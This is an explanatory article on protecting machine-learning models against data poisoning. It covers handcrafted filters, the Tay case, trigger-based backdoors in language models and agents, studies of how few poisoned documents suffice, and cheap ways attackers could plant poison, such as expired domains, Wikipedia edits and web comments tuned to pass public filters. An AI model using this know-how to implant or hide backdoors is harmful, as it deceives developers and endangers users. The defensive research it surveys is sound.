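# Security by design for machine learning: handcrafted rules, AI filters and human data cleaning against poisoning

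## What does it mean to make a learned model secure by design?

**Security by design** is the practice of building protection against attack into a product from the start, instead of adding it after someone has broken in. The idea comes from software engineering, but machine learning complicates it because a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. Anyone who can place examples in the training data therefore has some influence over the model. **Poisoning** means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Developers have three main ways to stop it before training begins: fixed rules written by people, a second model that filters the data, and people who inspect and clean the data.

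### From written code to learned behaviour

The modern practice of security by design owes much to Code Red, a computer worm that spread through Microsoft's web server software in July 2001 by exploiting a single-line error in code that ran by default. The following January, the company stopped developing new software for two months, paired security experts with developers and had them fix every security bug they knew of. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) traces Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a routine of checks that engineers carry out while they build a program and before its release, to that episode. After the lifecycle was introduced, the number of reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. Successive products differ in many ways, so the lifecycle may not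 account for all of the decline, and the paper's authors worked at Microsoft. By 2020, 122 organisations had adopted some form of it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now urges the whole industry to take the same approach. In *Secure by Design*, CISA asks manufacturers to remove most exploitable flaws before a product reaches the market and to take on the burden of security, which they have tended to leave to customers.

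Engineers have good tools for securing ordinary code. Code Red exploited a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than it can hold. A static analysis tool can look for such faults without running the program. It turns the source code into a map of the paths the program could take, then searches the map for patterns that break a coding rule. An engineer can identify the faulty line, replace it, and confirm that the fault is gone.

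A learned model's behaviour is stored in a large set of numbers, often billions, which no person chose and which rarely mean anything individually. If a spam filter lets through every message that contains a certain word, the cause may be a few dozen messages that it learned from a year ago. Someone who reads the training program will find nothing wrong. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that static analysis for attacks of this kind had received little study. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* says that software security depends on understanding how a component works, and that understanding is mostly missing for learned components.

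Securing a learned model is partly a matter of ordinary software security. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, argue on CISA's behalf that AI is a type of software and that its makers should begin with the security practices everyone else already follows. An attacker who wants to change a model's outputs may find it easier to break into the server than to tamper with the learning. Ordinary practices do solve part of the problem. A company that leaves its training data open to any employee, for example, can restrict access to it. But poisoning need not involve a break-in. When a developer collects text from public web pages or trains on what users type, an attacker can contribute data the same way everyone else does, and access controls do little to prevent this because the source has to stay open. Lai and Spring themselves grant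 that data management for AI differs in important ways from what other software requires.

Industry was slow to adjust. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Many security analysts had assumed that the popular toolkits for building models came with protection. Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, more than named any other attack.

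### How training works and how poisoning changes it

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called **parameters**. During training, a program feeds the model an example, compares the output with the desired answer and computes the **loss**, a number that grows with the error. It then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next example. A spam filter learns this way from messages labelled "spam" or "wanted". A large language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of general text (**pretraining**), then trains on a smaller set that shapes particular behaviour (**fine-tuning**).

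Suppose that *D* is the set of clean examples and *Dₚ* the set of **poisoned examples**, the items an attacker has planted or altered. The developer, who cannot tell them apart, trains on the union of the two:

*D′ = D ∪ Dₚ*

Training lowers the loss over the whole of *D′*. It does not distinguish legitimate examples from planted ones, so both affect the parameters. The attacker tries to choose *Dₚ* so that a model that fits *D′* well also behaves as the attacker wants.

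*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. A spam filter that learns from its users' reports can illustrate all three.

An **indiscriminate** attack lowers a model's overall performance. If a prankster reports hundreds of ordinary newsletters and invoices as spam and marks junk as wanted, the spam filter becomes less accurate for everyone. This is a nuisance, but a developer who tests the filter on trustworthy messages will see the accuracy drop.

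A **targeted** attack causes errors in chosen cases while leaving general performance largely intact. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest company that sends out large amounts of spam containing a competitor's name. The filter learns to associate the name with spam and sends the competitor's genuine promotions to the junk folder. It still sorts every other message correctly, so its overall accuracy hardly changes.

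In a **backdoor** attack, the model's behaviour changes only when the input contains a particular signal, the **trigger**. Suppose an attacker plants messages that all contain the nonsense word "plimberwick" and are all labelled "wanted". The filter learns that the word marks good mail, so any spam that includes it reaches the inbox, while other spam is still caught. Ordinary testing will not reveal the problem because nobody else writes "plimberwick". In a targeted attack, the competitor's promotions are misclassified without any change to the messages, whereas a backdoor attacker has to put the trigger into each message that is to benefit. In the best-known demonstration, from 2017, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a yellow sticker on them.

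Checking labels would stop the prankster's false reports but not the dishonest company's flood, because the messages in that flood really are spam and are labeled as spam. An attack like this, in which every example carries a label that looks correct, is called **clean-label poisoning**.

Shafahi and colleagues introduced a subtler version for images in 2018. An image classifier converts each picture into a list of numbers that summarises its features. The attacker makes small changes to a picture of, say, a parrot until its list nearly matches that of one particular picture of a dog. The altered picture still looks like a parrot and is still labelled "parrot", so a person comparing pictures with labels would find nothing wrong. A model trained on the altered picture will mistake that dog picture for a parrot. Cinà and colleagues point out that the method works only in fine-tuning where the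 part of the model that computes the list stays fixed, since retraining that part makes the two pictures' lists differ again.

### The case of Tay

The chatbot Tay is the most famous supposed case of poisoning, though what happened to it is less certain than its fame suggests. A financial technology firm interviewed by Siva Kumar and colleagues gave Tay as the reason it worried about poisoning.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to talk like an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and intended it to keep learning language patterns from its conversations. A few hours after the launch, someone on the message board 4chan urged others to bombard the bot with racist,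 misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay soon began posting similar language. Within 16 hours it had tweeted more than 95,000 times, and Microsoft suspended the account.

On 24 March, Microsoft attributed the trouble to the way Tay learned: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". It said these responses reflected how some people were treating the bot. A day later, Microsoft apologised, now blamed a "coordinated attack", and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack" (CNN, 2016). CNN also reported that users had found they could make Tay post whatever they liked by telling it to "repeat after me".

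The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports, from a search of Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated using that command. Copying on request takes no learning, and if IEEE Spectrum is right that Microsoft had built the function in, the fault was a badly chosen handwritten feature. The blog post *Repeat After Me* goes further and argues that the abuse had nothing to do with learning.

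Some of the tweets do not fit that account. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered, without anyone dictating the reply, that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as proof that the bot had absorbed the trolls' language, but the inference is weak, because a program that had already learned from public internet text could have combined those names without 4chan's help. Settling the matter would require Tay's training records, or a copy of the model from before the launch to test with the same question. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had learned from its tormentors. This is still unclear, so Tay was certainly abused but only possibly poisoned. Both surveys by Cinà and colleagues are less careful and list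 Tay among the real-world cases of poisoning because it learned offensive statements from users.

The distinction matters to a designer because the remedies differ. An ordinary review of features before release should have caught the repeat command. If Tay did learn from its users, their messages were training data and needed the same care as the rest. Microsoft had described its original data as "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Reporters at CNN and The Verge concluded from the bot's behaviour that the messages it received after launch got no similar treatment, though Microsoft did not confirm this. The company's next chatbot, Zo, had a cruder safeguard that shut down conversations about politics, religion and other contentious subjects, whatever Zo might have learned about them.

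### Where the defences sit

A model's data passes through a series of stages, and poison can enter at more than one of them.

The process starts with **collection**. Few organisations can afford to produce all their own data in a controlled setting, so they take it from the internet, outside vendors or users, and an attacker may be among the contributors. The next stage is **labelling**, in which people or an outside service attach the desired answers; a dishonest or careless labeller can attach wrong ones. **Data cleaning**, which the research literature also calls sanitisation, then removes or corrects suspect examples. In the **training** stage, a developer may train from scratch, fine-tune someone else's model, or pay a third party to do all the work, in which case the third party can put in a backdoor. The last stage is **release**. This ends the process for many products, but a model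 that keeps learning from its users, as Microsoft intended for Tay, returns to collection under much worse conditions.

Most of the defences belong in the first half of this sequence. A **handcrafted rule** is a fixed test that a person has written, such as a blocklist or a limit on repetition. An **AI filter** is a second model, separate from the one in training, which judges the content of each example; when developers make one by giving instructions to a large language model, it goes by the name of **LLM judge**. People can do the same work by reading. There are also **statistical filters**, which score examples by numbers such as their distance from the rest and remove the extremes. Here is how each might look in the case of the spam filter:

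| Method | Stage | Acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted rule for data | Collection, cleaning | Data | Accept at most 20 spam reports a day from one account |
| Statistical filter | Cleaning | Data | Drop messages whose word counts lie far from those of others with the same label |
| AI filter | Cleaning | Data | An LLM judge reads each reported message and flags reports that look false |
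| Human cleaning | Labelling, cleaning | Data | Staff read a sample of the reports and correct the labels |
| Handcrafted rule for outputs | Release | Model | Never send mail from a user's own contacts to the junk folder, whatever the model's score |

Handcrafted rules can apply to a model's training data or to its outputs. A rule for data keeps certain examples away from the model, while a rule for outputs limits the damage the model can do whatever it has learned, as Zo's ban on politics did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) favours output rules as a backstop. Its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) recommends explicit "if-then" rules and other components outside the model to restrict its effect on the wider system, but notes that such limits may take away some of the benefit of using a learned model.

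An output rule does not remove any poison. The rule about contacts would let the competitor's promotions through only to customers who had saved the address. It would do nothing about "plimberwick", because its author was not thinking of spam that gets through. Designers can write output rules only for harms that someone has foreseen, and an attacker with a backdoor can choose a harm that nobody foresaw.

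Data filters have a different weakness, which is that they only work on data the defender has. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can clean its own few thousand examples but not the text somebody else used for pretraining, so it has to examine the model itself. It can, for instance, search for a small change to the input that flips the model's answers, since that change may be the trigger. Defenders who control the training can also cap how far any single example moves the parameters.

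### Measuring a defence

Three measures recur in tests of these methods. Two of them describe the filter:

- **Detection rate** = poisoned examples flagged ÷ all poisoned examples
- **False positive rate** = clean examples flagged ÷ all clean examples

The third describes the model that comes out of training:

- **Attack success rate** = attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted ÷ all attempts

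To measure how well the "plimberwick" backdoor works, a tester would add the word to 500 spam messages and count how many reach the inbox. If 450 do, the attack success rate is 90%. Even a clean filter lets some spam through, so the tester would also run the same 500 messages through an unpoisoned model. If that model passes 15, the backdoor accounts for the difference.

Suppose a dataset contains one million messages, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter removes 950 poisoned messages and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 clean messages. Fewer than one in eleven flagged messages is poisoned, so anyone reviewing them by hand will spend most of the time on clean ones. Discarding everything flagged would remove only about 1% of the data, which may not matter much unless the false positives mostly affect one group,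 such as people who write in a particular dialect.

If a filter removes 950 of 1,000 poisoned examples, the model still learns from the other 50. If 50 are enough to implant the backdoor, the attack may succeed as often as it would have with no filter. But an attack that needs 500 would be stopped even by a filter that caught only 60%, since 400 would remain. A detection rate is therefore little help in judging safety unless we know how many poisoned examples the attack needs.

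A detection rate applies only to the attack used to measure it. A filter that catches 95% of one sort of poisoned example may catch almost none of another, and an attacker who knows how the filter works can write examples to get past it. Cinà and colleagues observe that most defences stop one attack each, and that few researchers had tested theirs against an attacker who adapts. They distinguish security by design from security by obscurity on this basis, since a sound defence should hold up even when the attacker understands it. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* advises developers to be careful about what they publish, and secrecy may well slow an attacker down. Cinà and colleagues would accept secrecy as an extra layer, but not as the main defence.

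Attack success rate comes closest to what a developer wants to know. A researcher who planted the backdoor can measure it exactly, but a developer who suspects that a stranger planted one can't, because they don't know which word to put in the 500 messages.

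## How much poison does a filter have to catch?

A filter works if the poisoned examples it misses are too few to teach the model what the attacker wants. Until 2025, researchers who studied pretraining usually thought of "too few" as a percentage, and assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. This reassured the makers of large models, because larger models train on more data and an attacker would therefore need more poisoned documents to reach the same share.

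### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a given amount of computing. In separate runs, they trained the two smallest on half and double that amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

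The researchers tested a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a number that is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the backdoor failed. No run used a number in between, so the threshold for this backdoor could lie anywhere from 100 to 250.

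Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model learned the backdoor just as well, despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. The trigger's absence from the clean text probably also matters, because the model can't learn a different response to it there.

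The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A curve the researchers fitted to these runs implies that an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger, though they warn that other curves would fit as well. Training settings mattered far more than dataset size. When the learning rate (which controls how far each example moves the parameters) was 16 times higher, 20 poisoned examples did what had otherwise taken 90.

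Each backdoor produces only one fixed response to one fixed phrase. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. The study also didn't establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives a commercial model's later safety training. In a small trial, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor to below 30%. But those examples directly countered the planted behaviour, so a developer would need to know what that behaviour was to write them.

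### Does later training finish the job?

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether clean training after pretraining reliably removes the effects of poisoned data. If it did, a filter could safely miss much of the poison.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models that they then turned into agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. The backdoor, which made the agent take a harmful action, survived all the later training, which used only clean data, and was stronger in larger models. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent took the harmful action in any of them. With the most effective design, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for the 600-million-parameter agent and 93% for the 4-billion-parameter agent.

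Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where the poison was text that favours one company over a rival. At the same 0.1% share, a poisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did after pretraining. After clean fine-tuning, the gap fell to 2.6 points, though smaller models kept more of the bias. The two studies differ in the planted behaviour, the form of the poison and the later training. It isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement, so a developer can't count on later training to remove the effects of poison that a filter missed.

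Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, using a trigger that worked less well. The success rate fell from 20.0% with roughly 500,000 poisoned documents to 1.4% with 2,500, or 0.0005% of the data. These were single runs, and 50,000 documents gave only 0.8%, so the figures at the low end are noisy. Still, they suggest that 250 documents would have had very little effect in this setup. The researchers nevertheless conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall" (detection rate). For an agent with millions of users, even a 1.4% success rate would be a serious failure.

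### Other attacks, other thresholds

The closest thing to a replication in fine-tuning comes from Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and tried to plant a harmful action that the agent would take only after a trigger. Again, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady relation to their share. But more poisoned examples were needed. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 and commonly did so only from about 1,000. The study was also a weaker test of whether the share matters than the one by Souly and colleagues, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

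Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the results. Four runs on the same data mixture that differed only in their random starting point ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. A defender therefore needs to keep the amount of poison somewhat below the threshold.

The one effect of the clean examples was to keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 backdoored models also misbehaved on more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, which a tester could notice. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, only 5 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved that often. A filter that removes half the poison could in principle leave a working backdoor that is harder to spot than the original.

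*PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning, reports that ten poisoned examples can be enough to bias a model's answers on one kind of task, although average success on two other tasks was only 22% and 12%. In one test, the ten examples contained seven different years, and the models produced 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the examples.

| Training | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Source |
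|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 failed, 250 worked | Souly and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | German after a trigger | 50 to 90 | Souly and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, 4-billion-parameter agent | Harmful action after a trigger | None worked below 750; common from about 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, several tasks | Biased answers on one task | 10 can be enough | *PoisonForge* |

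So the figure of 250 does not hold in every setting, and there is no threshold below which a developer can call leftover poison harmless. Across experiments, however, a large clean dataset offers little protection against a backdoor.

### When the percentage matters

Some poisoning does depend on the percentage of the data that is poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 gave a model a hidden preference about as strongly as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. In one earlier case, a backdoor planted through people's ratings of a model's answers failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites a recent formula that uses the poisoned fraction as one of its inputs to predict how well a language model will learn.

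A likely explanation is that a general preference can appear in almost any answer, so every clean example counteracts it, whereas clean examples give the model no information about a trigger they don't contain. This explanation is incomplete, because the backdoor in the ratings had a trigger and still depended on the percentage.

A filter has an easier task when an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Removing 90% of the poison from the dataset of 5,000 would leave 200 poisoned examples among 3,200, or about 6% instead of 40%. The developer could lower the percentage further by adding clean data.

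However, adding clean data to poisoned data can make a backdoor more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and on none of the others. With that many clean lists, about 500 poisoned lists were enough to create the backdoor.

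Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German to the task, and nothing shows when the user asks about something else. Clean lists have the task without the name, which leaves the name as the only explanation. If *P* is the number of poisoned examples and *C* the number of clean ones, the share of the trait that the trained model picks up is

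*L = 1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + qC))*

Here *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, while *a* and *b* reflect how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (*a* = 50, *b* = 1,500) and *q* = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. If a filter then removed 90% of the poison, *L* would drop to 0.25. The filter would have to remove 99% to bring *L* back to 0.03.

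The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones, and unrelated data often weakened or removed it. Nearly all the evidence comes from fine-tuning small models, but it still undermines the natural safety check of training a test model on a suspicious batch of data. A batch that seems harmless in that test may become harmful in the full dataset.

### How much poison can an attacker plant?

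The detection rate a filter needs depends on how much poison arrives, and planting it used to be cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten large image datasets that consisted of lists of web addresses. Each user downloaded the images from those addresses, and some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what users received. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million. In a private test, 1,000 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

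Wikipedia had a different weakness. Developers train on periodic copies of it, and a malicious edit made just before a page is copied stays in the copy even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring the limits and bans that Wikipedia would probably have imposed. They also checked two of the image datasets and found no sign that anyone had already bought expired domains to poison them.

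Six of the datasets have since added digital fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has been altered, and the most popular download tool can check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without any.

Graf and colleagues studied a route that is harder to close, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They did not post anything on real sites, but simulated each step with pages from a large public web archive:

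- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the usual quality filters.

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to try around 190,000 pages, of which some 6,500 would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues estimate a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which automated posting could reach. The estimate is based on one set of quality filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

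Those quality filters discarded 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of the pages with genuine comments. Because they removed poisoned and clean pages at nearly the same rate, they barely changed the proportion of poison in the remaining data, although an attacker would have to post about 18 times as many comments to get the same number through.

### The detection rate a filter needs

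If an attacker plants *P* poisoned examples and the developer can tolerate *T*, the filter needs a detection rate of at least

*1 − T/P*

Suppose the developer wants at most 100 poisoned documents to remain, because attacks with that many failed in the pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues. If the attacker planted 250, the filter has to catch at least 60% of them. For 1,000 it has to catch 90%, and for 10,000 it has to catch 99%. In fine-tuning, where 50 examples may be enough for an attack, the developer should tolerate fewer poisoned examples, so the filter should catch a larger share.

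The developer rarely knows *P*, so it helps to do the same calculation from the attacker's side. To get 250 documents past a filter with a 90% detection rate, an attacker has to plant 2,500, and at 99% they have to plant 25,000. Someone who posts comments by machine may be able to plant that many, but a dishonest contractor who writes a few hundred examples for a fine-tuning dataset can't, at least not without drawing attention. Anything that limits how much one source can contribute therefore makes it easier to filter out enough of the poison.

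High detection rates are also hard to confirm. If a filter catches all 100 poisoned examples that a tester plants, its true miss rate could still be 2% or 3%. The tester would need about 300 examples without a miss to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

### When poison is very rare

Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 100 million, and the filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It removes 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. The remaining 25 are probably too few for a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted.

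Checking the flagged documents by hand would be slow, because only about one in 4,400 is poisoned, compared with nearly one in eleven flagged messages in the earlier spam example. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person, who would come across a poisoned document roughly once a week. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 440,000. A filter for rare poison can therefore be good enough for automatic deletion but almost useless for finding out whether an attack has taken place.

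### Two filters in a row

Running a second filter on whatever the first lets through can raise the detection rate. If each filter misses 30% of the poison and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same examples, the pair still misses 30%. Out of 1,000 poisoned documents, 90 would remain in the data in the first case and 300 in the second. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were too few.

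Real pairs of filters usually fall somewhere in between. The share of poisoned examples that gets past both is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate *on the examples that the first one missed*. If each filter misses 30% of the poisoned examples when tested alone, but the second misses 60% of those that got past the first, the pair misses 18%. To measure this, a developer has to run both filters on the same poisoned examples and count the ones that both miss. False positives need the same check, since two filters that each discard 1% of clean data can together discard up to 2%.

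It is optimistic to assume that two filters' misses are independent when there is an attacker. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filtering tools before posting anything. Such an attacker would discard the drafts that either filter catches and post only those that pass both. The two filters would then have nearly all their misses in common, however different their misses were in an ordinary test.

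## What do handcrafted rules keep out?

Handcrafted rules discard most of the raw web text that developers collect for language models. The rules are mainly meant to remove junk such as menus, error pages and spam, but a poisoned example doesn't have to look like junk. The protection a rule gives depends on what it tests and what the attacker can change.

Rules can test the examples in a dataset, search training code for known faults, or limit the model itself during training or afterwards.

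### Tests on data

Most tests on data are simple. A format test checks the shape of an example, such as whether a document has at least 50 words or a date field contains a date. A range test sets the lowest and highest number a field may hold. A blocklist names addresses, words or accounts that the developer refuses. Repetition tests measure how much of a document is repeated lines or phrases, and duplicate tests look for copies of the document elsewhere in the dataset.

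Range tests have a clear mathematical justification. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One training step changes the weights by

*Δw = −η · e · x*

where *x* is the example's list of inputs, *e* measures the model's error on that example and *η* is the learning rate. For the same error, an input that is ten times as large moves its weight ten times as far. A medical record with an age of 4,000 can therefore pull on the weight for age as hard as 50 records of eighty-year-olds.

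*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) tested the effect of limits on pixel values, using pictures of handwritten ones and sevens in which every pixel normally has a value between 0 and 1. Raising the upper limit for poisoned pictures made the attack much more effective. A range test therefore limits the strength of each poisoned example, but it doesn't stop an attacker from planting more examples within the range.

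### One page through a web-text rule set

FineWeb is a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists FineWeb's filtering steps in order. Many of the rules come from Gopher, an earlier language model, and *FineWeb2* (2025) and *AboutMe* (2024) give their exact thresholds.

An invented blog page about growing tomatoes on a balcony has 34 lines of text after a program strips out the layout. Ten are paragraphs, totalling 500 words. A six-item menu appears at the top and bottom, and there are six reader comments, each under a one-word user name. An attacker planted one of the comments, which claims in 38 words that one brand of fertiliser doubles the harvest and that its rival kills the plants.

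The first step compares the page's address with a blocklist of adult sites, and the page passes. Next, the page needs a score of at least 0.65 for English from a language detector, and it easily gets one. The detector is a small learned model, so this step is not purely a handcrafted rule. The repetition tests reject a page if more than 30% of its lines are repeats, or if its most common two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of its characters. The second copy of the menu repeats six of the page's 34 lines, or 18%, so the page passes again.

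Some further rules come from C4, an older dataset. One of them removes text that contains a curly bracket, because, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains, curly brackets usually belong to program code. The tomato page has none. What remains is a series of counts:

| Measurement | Needed to pass | With the planted comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 to 100,000 | 706 | 667 |
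| Symbols per word | At most 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | At most 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Lines that end with an ellipsis | At most 30% | 3% | 3% |
| Common words such as "the" and "of" | At least 2 | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| Lines that end with punctuation | More than 12% | 47% | 47% |
| Characters in repeated lines | Less than 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Lines shorter than 30 characters | Less than 67% | 53% | 53% |

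The page passes every test by almost the same margins as it would without the planted comment, because the tests measure the whole page and the comment makes up only about 5% of its words. None of the tests checks whether the fertiliser works. The page would fail if the attacker had pasted the comment 40 times, because about two thirds of its characters would then be in repeated lines.

The thresholds in these rules are chosen to find text that makes a better model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 web crawl on measurements such as the share of lines that end with punctuation, and set each threshold where documents from the worse version were overrepresented. The punctuation rule removed about 10% of the tokens, whereas the C4 rule it replaced would have removed 30%. This method suits its purpose, but neither version of the crawl was a sample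 of an attacker's work.

### Cheap, inspectable and exact

The most obvious advantage of rules is their low price. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, puts the cost of filtering 252.6 billion web documents at about $11,300 in rented computing time, or one dollar for every 22 million documents. Limits on length removed 40% of the documents, limits on symbols 22%, limits on internal repetition 13%, and the blocklist of web addresses less than 1%. About 15% of the documents survived. Nearly two fifths of the computing time went to learned components, a language detector and a program that scores quality for later use, so the rules themselves cost about $7,000.

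Rules are also easy to inspect. When one rejects a good page, the developer can see which test the page failed and by how much, then adjust the threshold. And since a fixed rule isn't learned from data, an attacker can't poison it.

A rule can find an exactly defined pattern almost without error. To remove identical documents, the Olmo team's software converted each text into a 128-bit number called a hash. Identical texts always produce the same hash, and different texts almost never do. Removing the duplicates reduced the remaining documents from 38.7 billion to 12.7 billion. If an attacker had planted the same document 10,000 times, only one copy would have remained.

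Copies with small changes have different hashes, so another step compares the short word sequences that documents contain. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is

*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

or the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. *Olmo 3* treats documents as near-duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.8 and keeps the one crawled most recently, which left 9.8 billion documents. This makes sense for quality but can be awkward for security. The tomato page before the attack and the same page afterwards have a similarity of about 0.93, so the rule would discard the clean version and keep the one with the planted comment.

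How a crawler collects pages can block a route of attack. Graf and colleagues examined whether someone could plant text through automatically placed adverts. These adverts load only when a page's scripts run, and Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most open training datasets, saves pages without running them. The researchers checked more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text adverts. A developer whose crawler runs scripts would have less protection, although the researchers also loaded 10,000 of the pages with scripts running and found no text written by an advertiser.

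However, the original reason for many of the rules may be weakening. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares models trained on unfiltered samples of web text with models trained on what various filters left of those samples. One widely used rule set, RefinedWeb, left only 13% of the text. Small models did better with filtered text, but larger models that trained for long enough did best with no filter. Some of these larger models even improved when the researchers added documents with shuffled words.

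The experiments measured how well the models predicted ordinary text. They did not test whether an attacker could plant a backdoor, and a model that performs well despite nonsense in its training data may still learn from a well-written falsehood. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false content resembling good text could do harm, though they did not find much of it in Common Crawl. A developer who drops the rules because of this result would also lose whatever protection the rules happened to provide.

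### Planted comments

The simulation by Graf and colleagues gives an idea of how much protection that is. They put short questions and answers, on average 37.5 words long, in place of real comments and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. Of every 1,000 pages whose planted comment survived conversion to plain text, the filters let through:

| Stage | Share that passed the stage | Pages left from 1,000 |
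|---|---|---|
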